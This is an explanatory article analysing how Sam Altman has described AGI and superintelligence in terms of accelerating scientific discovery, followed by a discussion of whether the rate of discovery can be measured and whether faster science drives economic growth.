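# Sam Altman's scientific-discovery test for AGI

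## What Altman said about AGI in 2023 and March 2024

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In March 2024, on Lex Fridman's podcast, he called the question of when artificial general intelligence will arrive "very poorly formed". A few minutes later he said it would be "a huge deal" if a system significantly raised the world's rate of scientific discovery. People often quote the second remark as a criterion, the discovery-rate test, by which AI has reached the level that matters once it markedly speeds up the world's science. This test is more definite than anything he said in the interview.

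Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work, but no definition has general agreement. The best-known definition comes from OpenAI's Charter, which was new when The Next Web published *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* in April 2018. The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, scientific discovery is just one of many kinds of valuable work. Superintelligence means AI well beyond the best humans in nearly every field.

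Altman has used the term "AGI" loosely. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, he described AGI as AI "generally smarter than humans" and the first AGI as only a point on a continuum. He treated AI that can accelerate science separately, as "a special case" that might matter more than everything else. Faster science was thus a possible result of AGI, not part of its definition. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) still gave AGI as the object of OpenAI's mission but did not define it.

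### Superintelligence and new science in 2023

Altman first appeared on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2023, six days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Fridman asked whether large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text, could be the way to build AGI. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, Altman answered that they were part of the way, but that other very important things were missing. He did not think a system needed a body, but he said that one that cannot "significantly add to the sum total of scientific knowledge" is "not a super intelligence". He meant fundamental science, and he thought that doing it well would take ideas OpenAI did not yet have.

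Fridman had asked about AGI, but Altman answered about superintelligence. His test is also only a necessary condition. A system that adds nothing to science fails it, but Altman did not say that a system that adds a good deal is superintelligent, or that it is AGI. Fridman objected that the existing training data might already be enough for big breakthroughs, given the right prompts. Altman then returned to the term AGI. He said that if an oracle told him a future GPT-10 had turned out to be "a true AGI" with only small new ideas, he could believe it, though he would have guessed that it needed a big one.

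Later in the same conversation he said that GPT-4 was "definitely not an AGI" and that specific definitions were starting to matter, but he did not give one. He argued that if he read a science-fiction novel whose AGI character was GPT-4, he would think it was a bad book. He also mentioned an acquaintance who had told him that weekend that OpenAI had shipped an AGI and that daily life was going on as before. Altman disagreed that it was an AGI but said he took the point, and he made much the same point himself a year later.

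Altman again used scientific discovery as a test at Cambridge on 1 November 2023, when he accepted the Hawking Fellowship on behalf of OpenAI's team. Asked whether further scaling of language models, meaning larger models and more training, would lead to AGI, he said, "I think we need another breakthrough," according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman on AGI*. He said OpenAI could still get much further with its current approach, but within reason he did not expect this to produce something he considered critical to a general intelligence. He then switched terms ("Let's use the word superintelligence now") and said that a system that could not discover novel physics was not a superintelligence. He doubted that training a model to imitate human text would give it that ability.

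Because of the switch, reporters could present the remark as being about either AGI or superintelligence. The headline of Hermiston Herald's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says that ChatGPT is not the way* (2023) was about superintelligence, while the article had Altman saying that language models would not result in AGI. Two well-known critics took the remark as a concession about the technology. Gary Marcus, long a sceptic of deep learning, paraphrased it as "Deep learning is hitting a wall", and Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, read it as an admission of diminishing returns. Altman's wording in both 2023 statements makes it clear enough that he was applying the scientific test to superintelligence. Both are capability tests that concern what a system can do, and neither mentions how fast the world's science moves.

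### The interview of March 2024

OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023. He returned within days, and new members replaced most of the board. Fridman began their second interview by discussing these events, which Altman said had nearly destroyed the company. Metacast's *#419* (2024) dates the interview's publication to 18 March 2024.

By then Altman had been complaining about the term AGI for some time. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, he said he didn't think "anybody agrees anymore what AGI means", as VentureBeat's *In Davos, Sam Altman softens tone on AGI* reported. He also said AGI could come in the "reasonably close-ish future" and "will change the world much less than we all think", according to Euronews (2024).

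At 01:32:24 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, Fridman asked when humanity will build AGI. Altman said he used to love speculating about this but had since decided that the question was "very poorly formed", because people mean extremely different things by AGI. He thought it made more sense to ask when systems would be able to do "capability X or Y or Z" than when the world would "fuzzily cross this one mile marker". He described AGI as closer to a beginning than an ending, but more of a mile marker than either.

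Altman had just declined to say when AGI would arrive, but to avoid dodging the question he gave a forecast that did not use the term. He expected that by the end of the decade, and possibly somewhat sooner, there would be "quite capable systems" that people would look at and find really remarkable. He added that they would seem remarkable if we could see them now, but that we might have adjusted by the time they arrived. His forecast was therefore about when systems would impress someone looking at them from 2024.

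Fridman said that if Alan Turing or people in the 1990s had seen even GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, many experts would have called it AGI. Altman had made this argument himself a few months earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI*, from October 2023, reports him saying that many people would have accepted systems like GPT-4 as AGI ten years earlier. However, he told Fridman that GPT-3.5 had perhaps changed the world's expectations, which mattered, but that he did not think it had changed the world and did not expect anyone to look back on it as a threshold.

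Fridman asked whether Altman was looking for a major transition in the world. "For me, that's part of what AGI implies," Altman said. Fridman asked if he meant a transition like the singularity, the hypothetical point at which technical change becomes too fast for anyone to foresee what follows. "No, definitely not," Altman said. Fridman then suggested the internet and Google search as comparisons. Altman asked whether the global economy felt materially different from how it had felt before GPT-4. He supposed Fridman would say no, and Fridman did. Altman acknowledged that people define AGI in all sorts of ways, but repeated that for him a major transition "should be part of it".

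This is an outcome test, based on what changes in the world, and it is the only condition in the interview that Altman explicitly tied to the word AGI. It has had far less attention than the remark about science. It also sits uneasily with his statement at Davos in January that the world would "freak out for two weeks" over AGI and then go back to human things. The two statements are compatible if he was arguing at Davos against people who expected a singularity, since an economy could feel materially different and still fall well short of that. But he never said how different it would have to feel, or to whom.

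Fridman next asked what would be an impressive thing for an AGI to do if Altman were "alone in a room with the system." Altman qualified his answer, saying that the matter was "personally important" to him and "I don't know if this is the right definition." He then said that it was a huge deal when a system could "significantly increase the rate of scientific discovery in the world", because he believed that most real economic growth comes from scientific and technological progress.

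Fridman had asked for something a person could witness in a room, but Altman named the worldwide rate of scientific discovery, which nobody could observe from there. Fridman had not asked for a definition either; Altman brought in that word himself, to say that he was unsure of it. People who treat the remark as his definition of AGI therefore have some basis for doing so, but they have to leave out his hedge. Altman also gave no threshold for "significantly", and a number, a fourfold rise, came only in 2025.

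Altman's premise that most real growth comes from science and technology connects this answer to the previous one. If this is true, a system that raised the rate of discovery would eventually make the economy feel different, and the two conditions would be earlier and later stages of one process. Altman did not explicitly state this connection, and economists have objections to the premise that affect whether the rate of discovery can serve as a test.

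Fridman then restated the idea as an "actual, measurable rate of scientific discovery" and added that even a system with really novel scientific intuitions would be incredible. Altman said "Yeah." The word "measurable" was Fridman's, and Altman did not propose a way to measure anything. Novel intuitions also differ from the rate of discovery, because a system could show one researcher a startling idea without increasing the world's scientific output.

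Fridman asked Altman what he would ask the first AGI if someone handed it to him on a laptop. Altman called this a bad framework but went along with it, and said he found it surprisingly difficult to name a question he would expect the system to be able to answer. He would love to ask for the theory of everything in physics, but he did not think it would know. Fridman then suggested asking only for a yes or no on whether such a theory exists and whether there are alien civilizations. Altman said those questions would be high on his list, but he did not expect the first AGI to answer even those. He said people might have to invent more technology and "measure more things first", and the system might reply that it needed them to build a certain machine and make five measurements with it.

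That last suggestion matters for the discovery-rate test because it describes a bottleneck, a step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. If an answer depends on an instrument that nobody has built, a smarter system does not by itself bring the answer sooner. Altman had expressed a similar worry a few minutes earlier while discussing robots, when he said it would be "depressing" to have AGI and still need a human for everything in the physical world.

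Altman's 2024 description also places the first AGI below the bar he had set in 2023, when he required a superintelligence to discover novel physics. The first AGI he imagined in 2024 could not determine whether a final theory exists. His remark about the discovery rate applies to this lower level. Raising the rate is easier than discovering novel physics in one way, because a system could do it merely by making human researchers faster, without making any discoveries itself. It is harder in another way, because the rate is the whole world's and one brilliant result would not be enough.

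### The forecast and how people heard it

The published episode opens with a montage that places the end-of-decade forecast directly before the sentence "The road to AGI should be a giant power struggle." Altman said that sentence about three minutes into the interview, while discussing the board, an hour and a half before he made the forecast. Someone who heard only the first half-minute could therefore connect the date with AGI.

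Zvi Mowshowitz reported Altman's remarks accurately in *On Lex Fridman's Second Podcast*, a set of timestamped notes published in his newsletter the week after the interview. He recorded the forecast as one of capable systems, not AGI, and was unimpressed: "Well, yes, of course, that seems like a given?" He presented faster scientific progress as Altman's answer to what would be a huge deal, and wrote that AGI implies a transformation of the world, short of a singularity. He left out Altman's hedge about definitions and Altman's doubt that a first AGI could answer the science questions he would put to it.

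Mowshowitz was nearly right about the forecast. Many people already found GPT-4 remarkable, so it could fail only if progress more or less stopped. Some prominent people thought at the time that progress might be slowing. Bill Gates had said in October 2023 that he did not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4, and Marcus was talking about AI hitting a wall. The forecast had a little content because it went against these views, but it offered no way to distinguish a modest improvement from a world-changing one.

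Altman's refusal to predict a date for AGI can reasonably be defended. People who mean different things by the word learn little from such a date, but they can all check a predicted date for a named ability. He still held this view in January 2025, when, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, he said that some people would call any of OpenAI's five levels of AI progress AGI, and that the levels were meant to give "more specific grounding" than a yes or no.

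Altman's principle that the useful questions concern specific capabilities is sound, but he did not follow it in March 2024. He gave a date for his forecast without naming a particular capability, and when he discussed the rate of scientific discovery, he gave no date. Combining the two statements produces a prediction he did not make in that interview, that AI will transform science by 2030.

OpenAI still had some need for a single point at which AGI counted as attained. VentureBeat reported from Davos that the company's board was to determine when it had reached that point, and that Microsoft's licences covered only technology from before then. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, pressed Altman on this while Microsoft's chief executive sat beside him. Altman replied that the board would need "a time to sit down" and reconsider.

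## How Altman restated the test up to the end of 2025

In March 2024 Altman told Lex Fridman that AGI should involve a major transition in the world, but by December he expected much less of it. In an interview with Andrew Ross Sorkin of The New York Times at that month's DealBook Summit, he guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people think and "matter much less", according to TIME. He expected the world to go on mostly the same, with things growing faster, followed by "a long continuation from what we call AGI to what we call superintelligence".

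In an interview that Bloomberg Businessweek published in January 2025, Altman described a capability test for AGI that was based on skilled work and didn't involve science. He said he had no "deep, precise answers" yet about whether a system had to match the best people in a field or only the 98th percentile, or how autonomous it had to be. But he thought many people would call an AI "AGI-ish" if you could hire it as a remote employee and it was a great software engineer (quoted in Keegan, 2025, *Altman*).

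In his blog post *Reflections* the same week, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim for superintelligence. He mentioned faster science only when discussing superintelligence, writing that superintelligent tools "could massively accelerate scientific discovery and innovation" beyond what people can do alone. TIME concluded that, at least for Altman, the ability to accelerate discovery was a key difference between AGI and superintelligence. That was a fair reading in January, although Altman had described faster discovery as a result he hoped for from superintelligence, not as a way of recognising it.

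In *Three Observations*, published a month later in February, he connected faster science with AGI instead. He called AGI "a weakly defined term" and described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". This is again a test of capability, with no specific requirement for science. He also predicted that scientific progress would probably become much faster, and that "this impact of AGI may surpass everything else". He therefore treated faster science as an effect of AGI, as OpenAI's February 2023 post had.

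In May, Altman (2025) repeated the definition almost word for word to a Senate committee in *Testimony of Sam Altman*. He added that in 2026 AI might "unlock a new wave of scientific breakthroughs" by designing experiments in climate, health and national security. He was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's term, which runs to January 2029, so on his timetable the breakthroughs could come before AGI.

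### The fourfold figure

Altman first quantified the idea on 2 June 2025, at a conference in San Francisco held by the data company Snowflake. The moderator, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo, asked him and Snowflake's chief executive, Sridhar Ramaswamy, about AGI. Altman began by saying that how AGI is defined mostly "doesn't matter", because people define it differently and even "the same person often will define it differently" (AI Magazine, 2025). He also repeated his argument that people a few years earlier would have called the current ChatGPT AGI, according to BigDATAwire's *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts* (2025).

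According to the transcript accompanying The Manila Times' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says 2026 will mark a breakthrough in AI-driven discovery* (2025), a Reuters video, Altman said it mattered little whether people declared victory on AGI in 2024, 2026 or 2028, or on superintelligence in 2028, 2030 or 2032. He considered the smooth exponential curve of progress far more important. But he said a system "would satisfy any test I could imagine for an AGI" if it could either "autonomously discover new science" or be such an incredible tool that the world's rate of scientific discovery "like quadruples or something".

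This is the most definite version of the discovery-rate test he gave, but it is still loose. He qualified the fourfold figure with "or something" and gave neither a starting point for the comparison nor a way of counting discoveries. Passing the test is also sufficient for AGI but evidently not necessary, since he had just allowed that someone might date AGI to 2024, when nobody thought science had quadrupled its pace.

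The word "or" joins two different tests. Autonomous discovery is a capability test, which one system could pass with a single result in one field, even if the rest of science did not change. Altman did not say how big the discovery had to be, so on a literal reading a minor new theorem would count. The fourfold rise is an outcome test, which no demonstration could pass, because researchers in many fields would have to adopt the tool and their laboratories would have to keep up with the ideas it gave them. People using the system could still make all the discoveries, as in the March 2024 version.

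Either autonomous discovery or a fourfold speed-up in the world's science is enough to pass the test, so it is only as hard as the easier of the two, which is almost certainly autonomous discovery. People who quote the statement as requiring the speed-up make the test much harder to pass than Altman did. One discovery by a machine is also not evidence that the world's science has sped up, because either can happen without the other.

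His forecast for 2026, made on the same stage, was more modest than either half, because it involved neither autonomous discovery nor a quadrupling. He said he would bet that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) would start to help people discover new knowledge that year, "in some limited cases, at least in some small ways". An AI scientist that could "go discover new science" would come "at some point", and he called that a significant moment for the world. The opening of BigDATAwire's report dropped most of the hedging from the 2026 forecast, describing agents able to drive scientific discovery within a year.

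The Snowflake statement can be reconciled with what Altman said in 2023. He had then made the ability to discover new science a necessary condition for superintelligence, and now he made it a sufficient condition for AGI. Both can be true if systems gain this ability somewhere between AGI and superintelligence. A system could then become AGI well before it discovered anything.

The same month, however, on OpenAI's podcast, he treated scientific discovery as a sign of superintelligence. By that standard, an AI that made new discoveries would have passed the threshold for AGI some time earlier, so discovery could not mark the point at which AGI begins.

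Eight days after the Snowflake event, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence and that 2026 would probably bring systems able to "figure out novel insights". He said scientists had told him they were two or three times more productive than before AI. This is a different quantity from the fourfold figure, because a chemist who analyses her data three times faster does not triple the world's output of chemistry. The scientists he heard from also may not be typical. He also imagined AI research speeding up 10 or 120 times, so that a decade's worth would take a year or a month.

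In *Sam Altman thinks AI will have ‘novel insights’ next year*, Zeff (2025) called the essay a classic case of Altman "hyping up the promise of AGI" while playing down its arrival. But Altman used the term AGI only once in the essay, in an aside about how 2025 would have sounded to people in 2020. By then he was describing OpenAI as primarily "a superintelligence research company".

### Quantum gravity and the first "glimmer"

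According to an August 2025 CNBC headline, cited in Lockwood's online notes on AI forecasts, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". About six weeks later he used the term again in Berlin, in a conversation with the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing. Altman asked whether a future model, "GPT-8", would be AGI if it worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum physics, and could explain how it had done so. Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

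Requiring the model to explain its discovery makes this test harder to pass by accident. A system could find a correct theory through an enormous search of candidate equations, which would be weak evidence that it understood the problem. A blind search is less likely to produce an account of why the problem was worth attacking and why the obvious alternatives fail. Such an account is not conclusive, since a language model can write a plausible story about reasoning it never did.

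The Berlin question tests only capability, and one result in one field would settle it. At Cambridge in 2023, Altman had used novel physics as an example of what a superintelligence must be able to do, but in Berlin a spectacular piece of it was enough for AGI.

Altman called a similar feat superintelligence in an interview with the German newspaper Die Welt, which Fortune covered two days after the Berlin event. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), an updated version of that story, quotes him saying that within another couple of years AI might plausibly make discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own", which would start to feel like something "we could properly call superintelligence". This bar is a little higher than the one he set at Snowflake, where any new science would do. But physicists have tried and failed to solve quantum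 gravity for about a century, so a model that solved it could reasonably be called both AGI and superintelligence.

Altman also told Die Welt that he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no models that "do things that we ourselves cannot do". This is a firmer prediction than his March 2024 forecast of "quite capable systems" by the end of the decade, because a model that only impressed people would not fulfil it.

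In other conversations that autumn, Altman cared more about discovery than about the term AGI. According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman lays out bold vision for AGI*, he told Rowan Cheung, who runs the newsletter The Rundown AI, that he had several definitions of AGI. He was excited that AI was beginning to help with novel discovery, saying "this is like the thing". He predicted that people would panic for two weeks over AI's scientific breakthroughs and then get used to them, as he had said of AGI itself at Davos in 2024.

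On 17 October, Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen before an audience that GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that summer, was the first model in which you could see "a glimmer of AI doing new science" (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler, 2025). He meant "very tiny things", such as a new idea or useful help with a paper. He thought there was a chance GPT-6 could "really do it", and compared this to the leap in conversational ability from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

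Cowen asked what the head of a laboratory should do on the first morning with such a model. Altman suggested typing in the questions the lab was stuck on, and said the model might reply with an idea or with an experiment that someone would still have to run. Later in the conversation he said that discovering new science would be "the most important thing AI will do", without tying it to AGI or superintelligence. In November, Business Today (2025) reported that OpenAI expected systems capable of small scientific discoveries by 2026.

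### The research intern and the researcher

On a livestream in October, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also said they aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Pachocki said the second was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. The writer for The Information singled out the prediction for being so specific. The targets gave dates for named capabilities, as Altman had recommended in March 2024. However, they cover research on AI, so hitting them would not by itself mean that biology or physics was moving faster.

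OpenAI met the first target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, defined a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for every workday of human labour. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, although the available computing power had also grown considerably.

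The intern still needed supervision. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. They also still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. This fell short of the autonomous discovery in the first half of the Snowflake test. OpenAI did not expect overall progress to rise as fast as its counts of code and experiments, because the hardest tasks to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the new bottlenecks.

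OpenAI reported "strong progress" toward its March 2028 goal of a true automated researcher. Elsewhere in 2026, though, it said only that it believed AI systems may by then be doing "a significant fraction of our research" in tandem with its own researchers. This is a much weaker goal, and unless OpenAI settles on one wording before then, people will be able to argue about whether it met the target.

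### The charge of inconsistency

On the Big Technology Podcast in December 2025, Altman suggested that AGI had already happened. He proposed that everyone agree that it "kinda went whooshing by", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. "Okay, fine, we built AGIs," he said, adding that they had not changed the world that much but would in the long term. He regretted that "we never defined that". If "we" meant OpenAI, this is wrong, because its Charter has defined AGI since 2018.

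He then suggested defining superintelligence as a system that is better than any person, even one helped by AI, at being president of the United States, running a major company or running a very large laboratory. This definition tests capability. Science is one of the three jobs, and it consists of directing research. He did not mention the rate of discovery.

Critics had been complaining about his shifts for a year by then. In January 2025, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson criticized them in a piece that NDTV republished as *Be Wary Of Sam Altman's AI Doublespeak* (2025). She pointed out that he had admitted in the Businessweek interview that an old forecast of AGI by 2025 was "totally random", and had then breezily made a new one. She also contrasted his blog post, which stressed safety, with his remark at DealBook that many of the safety concerns do not arise at the moment of AGI. She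 worried that politicians who hear that AGI is close, and that life will carry on regardless, will see little need for regulation.

Olson's column is about dates and safety, not scientific discovery. The Verge's criticism that Altman was lowering the bar for AGI is more relevant. Keegan likewise wrote that Altman had admitted to moving the goalposts, but in the passage Keegan quoted, Altman admitted only that he had no precise answers.

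The December remark is the best evidence for the charge. In March 2024 Altman said that a major transition should be part of AGI, but in December 2025 he was willing to say that AGI had arrived without much of one. The two statements conflict unless he changed his mind about what the word means. A less demanding definition also suits OpenAI, whose stated mission is to build AGI.

A reasonable reply is that, as far as science is concerned, Altman kept valuing the same thing while his labels changed. From the "special case" of February 2023 to the interview with Cowen, he treated faster discovery as perhaps the most important thing AI could bring. He was also fairly open about the labels, telling the Snowflake audience that the same person will often define AGI in different ways.

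The reply covers Altman's priorities but not his thresholds. In 2025 alone, he gave four versions of the achievement that would count: a fourfold rise in the world's discoveries, any autonomous discovery, a solution to quantum gravity, and running a large laboratory better than anyone alive. Anyone checking whether he was right would need to know which one he meant.

The AGI label also mattered in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. One clause ended Microsoft's access once AGI was reached, and reportedly defined AGI as a system capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. The Decoder reported that the companies dropped this clause when they amended their agreement in April 2026. Microsoft now has a licence through 2032, and OpenAI (2026) described its remaining payments to Microsoft as "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress".

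## Whether a rate of discovery can be measured and would show AGI

Whether science has sped up fourfold can depend on the unit and the starting date, which Altman did not specify. Papers are the easiest unit to count. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives monthly submissions to arXiv, the largest server for preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. ArXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about four times the 9,869 in September 2016 and about twice the 20,569 in September 2024.

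Output has doubled since 2024 and has already quadrupled since 2016, so the result depends on the starting year. "Rate" could also mean the rate of growth, which has nearly quadrupled too, from about 10% a year between 2016 and 2024 to about 40% a year since then. None of this shows that science itself is moving four times as fast.

AI makes papers easier to write, whether or not they contain anything new. arXiv reported more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more "salami papers", in which researchers slice one study into several articles, according to Gault (2026). Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting a large number of low-quality papers.

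On 1 October arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month. Avasthi (2026) objected that how much enters the record each month would now depend on moderators' time rather than on how much science is done. Submissions have not yet fallen. October brought a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But the limit makes later months harder to compare with earlier ones.

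### Research productivity and solved problems

Economists have a measure that takes account of effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated research productivity by dividing the growth rate of something useful, such as crop yields, by the effective number of researchers working on it. They estimated that number from research spending and the wages of skilled workers.

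The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping up the doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which means research productivity fell by about 7% a year over some four decades. Productivity also fell in every other area the paper covers.

Chips improved at a steady rate throughout this decline, so research productivity can't be used to measure the rate of discovery. AI also makes research productivity ambiguous. A laboratory with ten scientists might start running 90 AI agents and double its results. Its research productivity would double if only people counted as researchers, but would fall by four-fifths if each agent also counted as one.

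*Should-Read*, Equitable Growth's short note on an earlier version of the paper, also questions the choice of constant percentage growth per researcher as the benchmark. By that standard, going from 1,000 to 2,000 components counts as the same progress as going from 10 billion to 20 billion. This seems reasonable for chips, but counting the components added instead would make today's researchers look vastly more productive than their predecessors.

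Counting important problems solved at least filters out thin papers, because a problem is listed only if someone thinks it matters. The method suits mathematics best, where people state problems in advance and can usually agree on whether a proof has settled one. AI has recently resolved many problems of this kind. Some may be part of a backlog that a new tool can clear quickly before progress slows, so the rate in one year may not last.

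In other sciences, the most important discoveries often answer questions nobody had listed. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?* (2025), give the example of plate tectonics. Before geologists understood that continents move, they tried to explain mountains by the cooling of the Earth, so a list of their open problems would have included many questions about cooling.

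Judging discoveries afterwards avoids this difficulty but takes a long time. An analysis by Matt Clancy that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that about 90% of the discoveries that won Nobel Prizes in 1970 had been published in the previous 20 years, but by 2015 the share was about 50%. Either great discoveries have become rarer or committees now take longer to recognise them. Either way, we will learn little from prizes about the science of 2026 for a decade or two.

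### How output can grow without progress

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that science has a "production-progress paradox". The number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures available, stayed constant or slowed. Besides the work of Bloom and colleagues, they cite a study by Park and colleagues which found that a shrinking share of papers were "disruptive", meaning that later papers cite them without also citing the work those papers built on. They also cite a survey in which scientists judged Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades between the 1910s and the 1980s to be about equally important.

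One explanation Narayanan and Kapoor offer for slow scientific progress is that scientists can read only so many papers. As more are published, readers fall back on work that is already famous, and unusual ideas are less likely to be noticed. Universities also reward publication, so researchers prefer projects that reliably produce papers. If this is why progress is slow, tools that speed up writing will slow it further. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such tools to extra lanes on a highway where the delay is at a toll booth.

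They also expect AI to add errors, since flawed uses of older machine learning had already affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. And they think AI might solve problems without giving people the understanding that normally comes from solving them. The mathematician William Thurston recalled that after he proved the main theorems about structures called foliations, others left the field even though interesting questions remained. They left because there was too little credit left to win and his results were hard to learn from.

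The evidence for the paradox is strong enough to rule out paper counts as a measure of discovery, but it is weaker evidence that discovery itself has slowed. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that every proxy has flaws (AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, is not "disruptive" by Park's measure) and that the decline is much clearer relative to effort than in total. Altman's test concerns the total. If ever more researchers make the same number of breakthroughs each year, research becomes less efficient, but the rate of discovery does not fall.

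Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, commented that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is about AI much like the language models of July 2025, whereas the company leaders it responds to were talking about very different future systems. This is a strong objection to their forecast, because the bottleneck in their argument is human attention. A system that could read every new paper, rerun the analysis and pick out the few results that matter would relieve that shortage. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could help find errors, provided journals and funders encourage it.

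Some evidence supports their critics too. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI tended to be more novel and receive more citations, and that the results depended heavily on how the researchers used AI. But this is a correlation, and citations measure attention at least as much as progress.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of the question, found gains for individual scientists but a narrowing of topics. It analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excluded computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI itself. A language model trained to recognise AI use from titles and abstracts, and checked against experts' judgments, identified 310,957 papers that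 used AI, less than 1% of the total.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who did not, and received 4.84 times more citations. The gain in papers resembles the two- or threefold gain in productivity that scientists had described to Altman. Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by placing each paper in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than samples of non-AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with one another, and some of these unconnected papers were very close together in the space, which suggests duplicated work.

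The 4.63% narrowing is small, and it is a difference between AI papers and other papers, not a change in science as a whole. Hao and colleagues could not fully establish cause and effect, although the gains remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers. Most of their data predate large language models. The finding about duplication matters most for measurement, because if two groups unknowingly do the same work, a count of papers includes the same advance twice.

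### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Even if the rate of discovery could be measured perfectly, it might rise slowly, because research has steps that AI cannot shorten. Suppose a project's steps must be done one after another, and AI eliminates a share *p* of the total time. The project then takes 1 − *p* of its original time, so it runs 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast, a result known as Amdahl's law. A fourfold gain would require AI to eliminate at least 75% of the project's time.

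Suppose a drug programme lasts ten years, with three to discover a promising molecule and seven to test it and win approval. If AI made discovery instant, the programme would still take seven years, so it would be only about 1.4 times as fast. If AI made discovery four times as fast, the programme would be about 1.3 times as fast. To finish the whole programme four times as fast, in two and a half years, testing would have to go nearly three times as fast even with instant discovery.

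Not every bottleneck model gives this result. If a model represents the productivity of science as four stages multiplied together, quadrupling any one of them quadruples overall productivity, however small the others are. *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, an essay on a personal website, uses such a model but concludes that slow clinical trials would limit the gain from better design. The limit in the drug example arises because the times of successive steps add up.

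The formula limits how soon a result arrives, but not necessarily how many results arrive each year. An industry might start trials of 40 drugs a year, of which four eventually succeed. If AI supplied four times as many equally good candidates and the industry quadrupled its trial capacity, 16 drugs a year would eventually succeed, although each would still spend seven years in testing. Better candidates could have the same effect without more trials, if 16 of the 40 succeeded.

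Altman spoke of a rate, so the relevant quantity is the number of discoveries per year, which could rise fourfold even if no single project ran four times as fast. But trials need patients, hospitals and money, and if capacity does not grow, extra candidates of the same quality wait in a queue. The rise would also be delayed, since in this example the number of successful drugs would not change for seven years after AI had transformed their discovery. Where each discovery depends on the one before, as when an experiment determines which instrument to build next, waiting times do limit the rate, and running more projects at once helps less.

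### Whether faster science drives growth

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute much of Altman's premise that most real economic growth comes from scientific and technological progress. Output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. They attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to private research and development (R&D) and about as much to public R&D and its wider benefits, which together make up only about a fifth of the growth. Roughly half came from capital, meaning more and better equipment per worker, and much of the rest came from factors such as better management and learning on the job.

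They conclude that AI will create more value by doing ordinary work than by doing research. They estimate that a given percentage increase in labour raises output about five times as much as the same percentage increase in R&D, and that the economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They also expect AI to automate many ordinary jobs before it can fully automate research. If so, AI could transform the economy well before it quadrupled the rate of discovery.

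The objection to these accounts is that they give research too little credit. Erdil and Barnett mention one version, in which the benefits of R&D spread so widely that many of them don't appear in the data. They reply that even if R&D drove all the productivity growth that extra labour and capital cannot explain, extra R&D spending would still raise output only about half as much as extra labour would.

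Another objection is that growth accounts count new machines as capital, even though firms buy many of them only because someone has invented better ones. In a standard growth model where capital earns 40% of income, the 0.8% yearly growth that labour and capital do not explain would eventually support about 1.3% yearly growth in output per hour, or about 70% of the total. R&D's share would rise from a fifth to about a third. Altman's premise is therefore defensible if "technological progress" includes every improvement in how people produce things, but not if it means only the work of scientists and laboratories.

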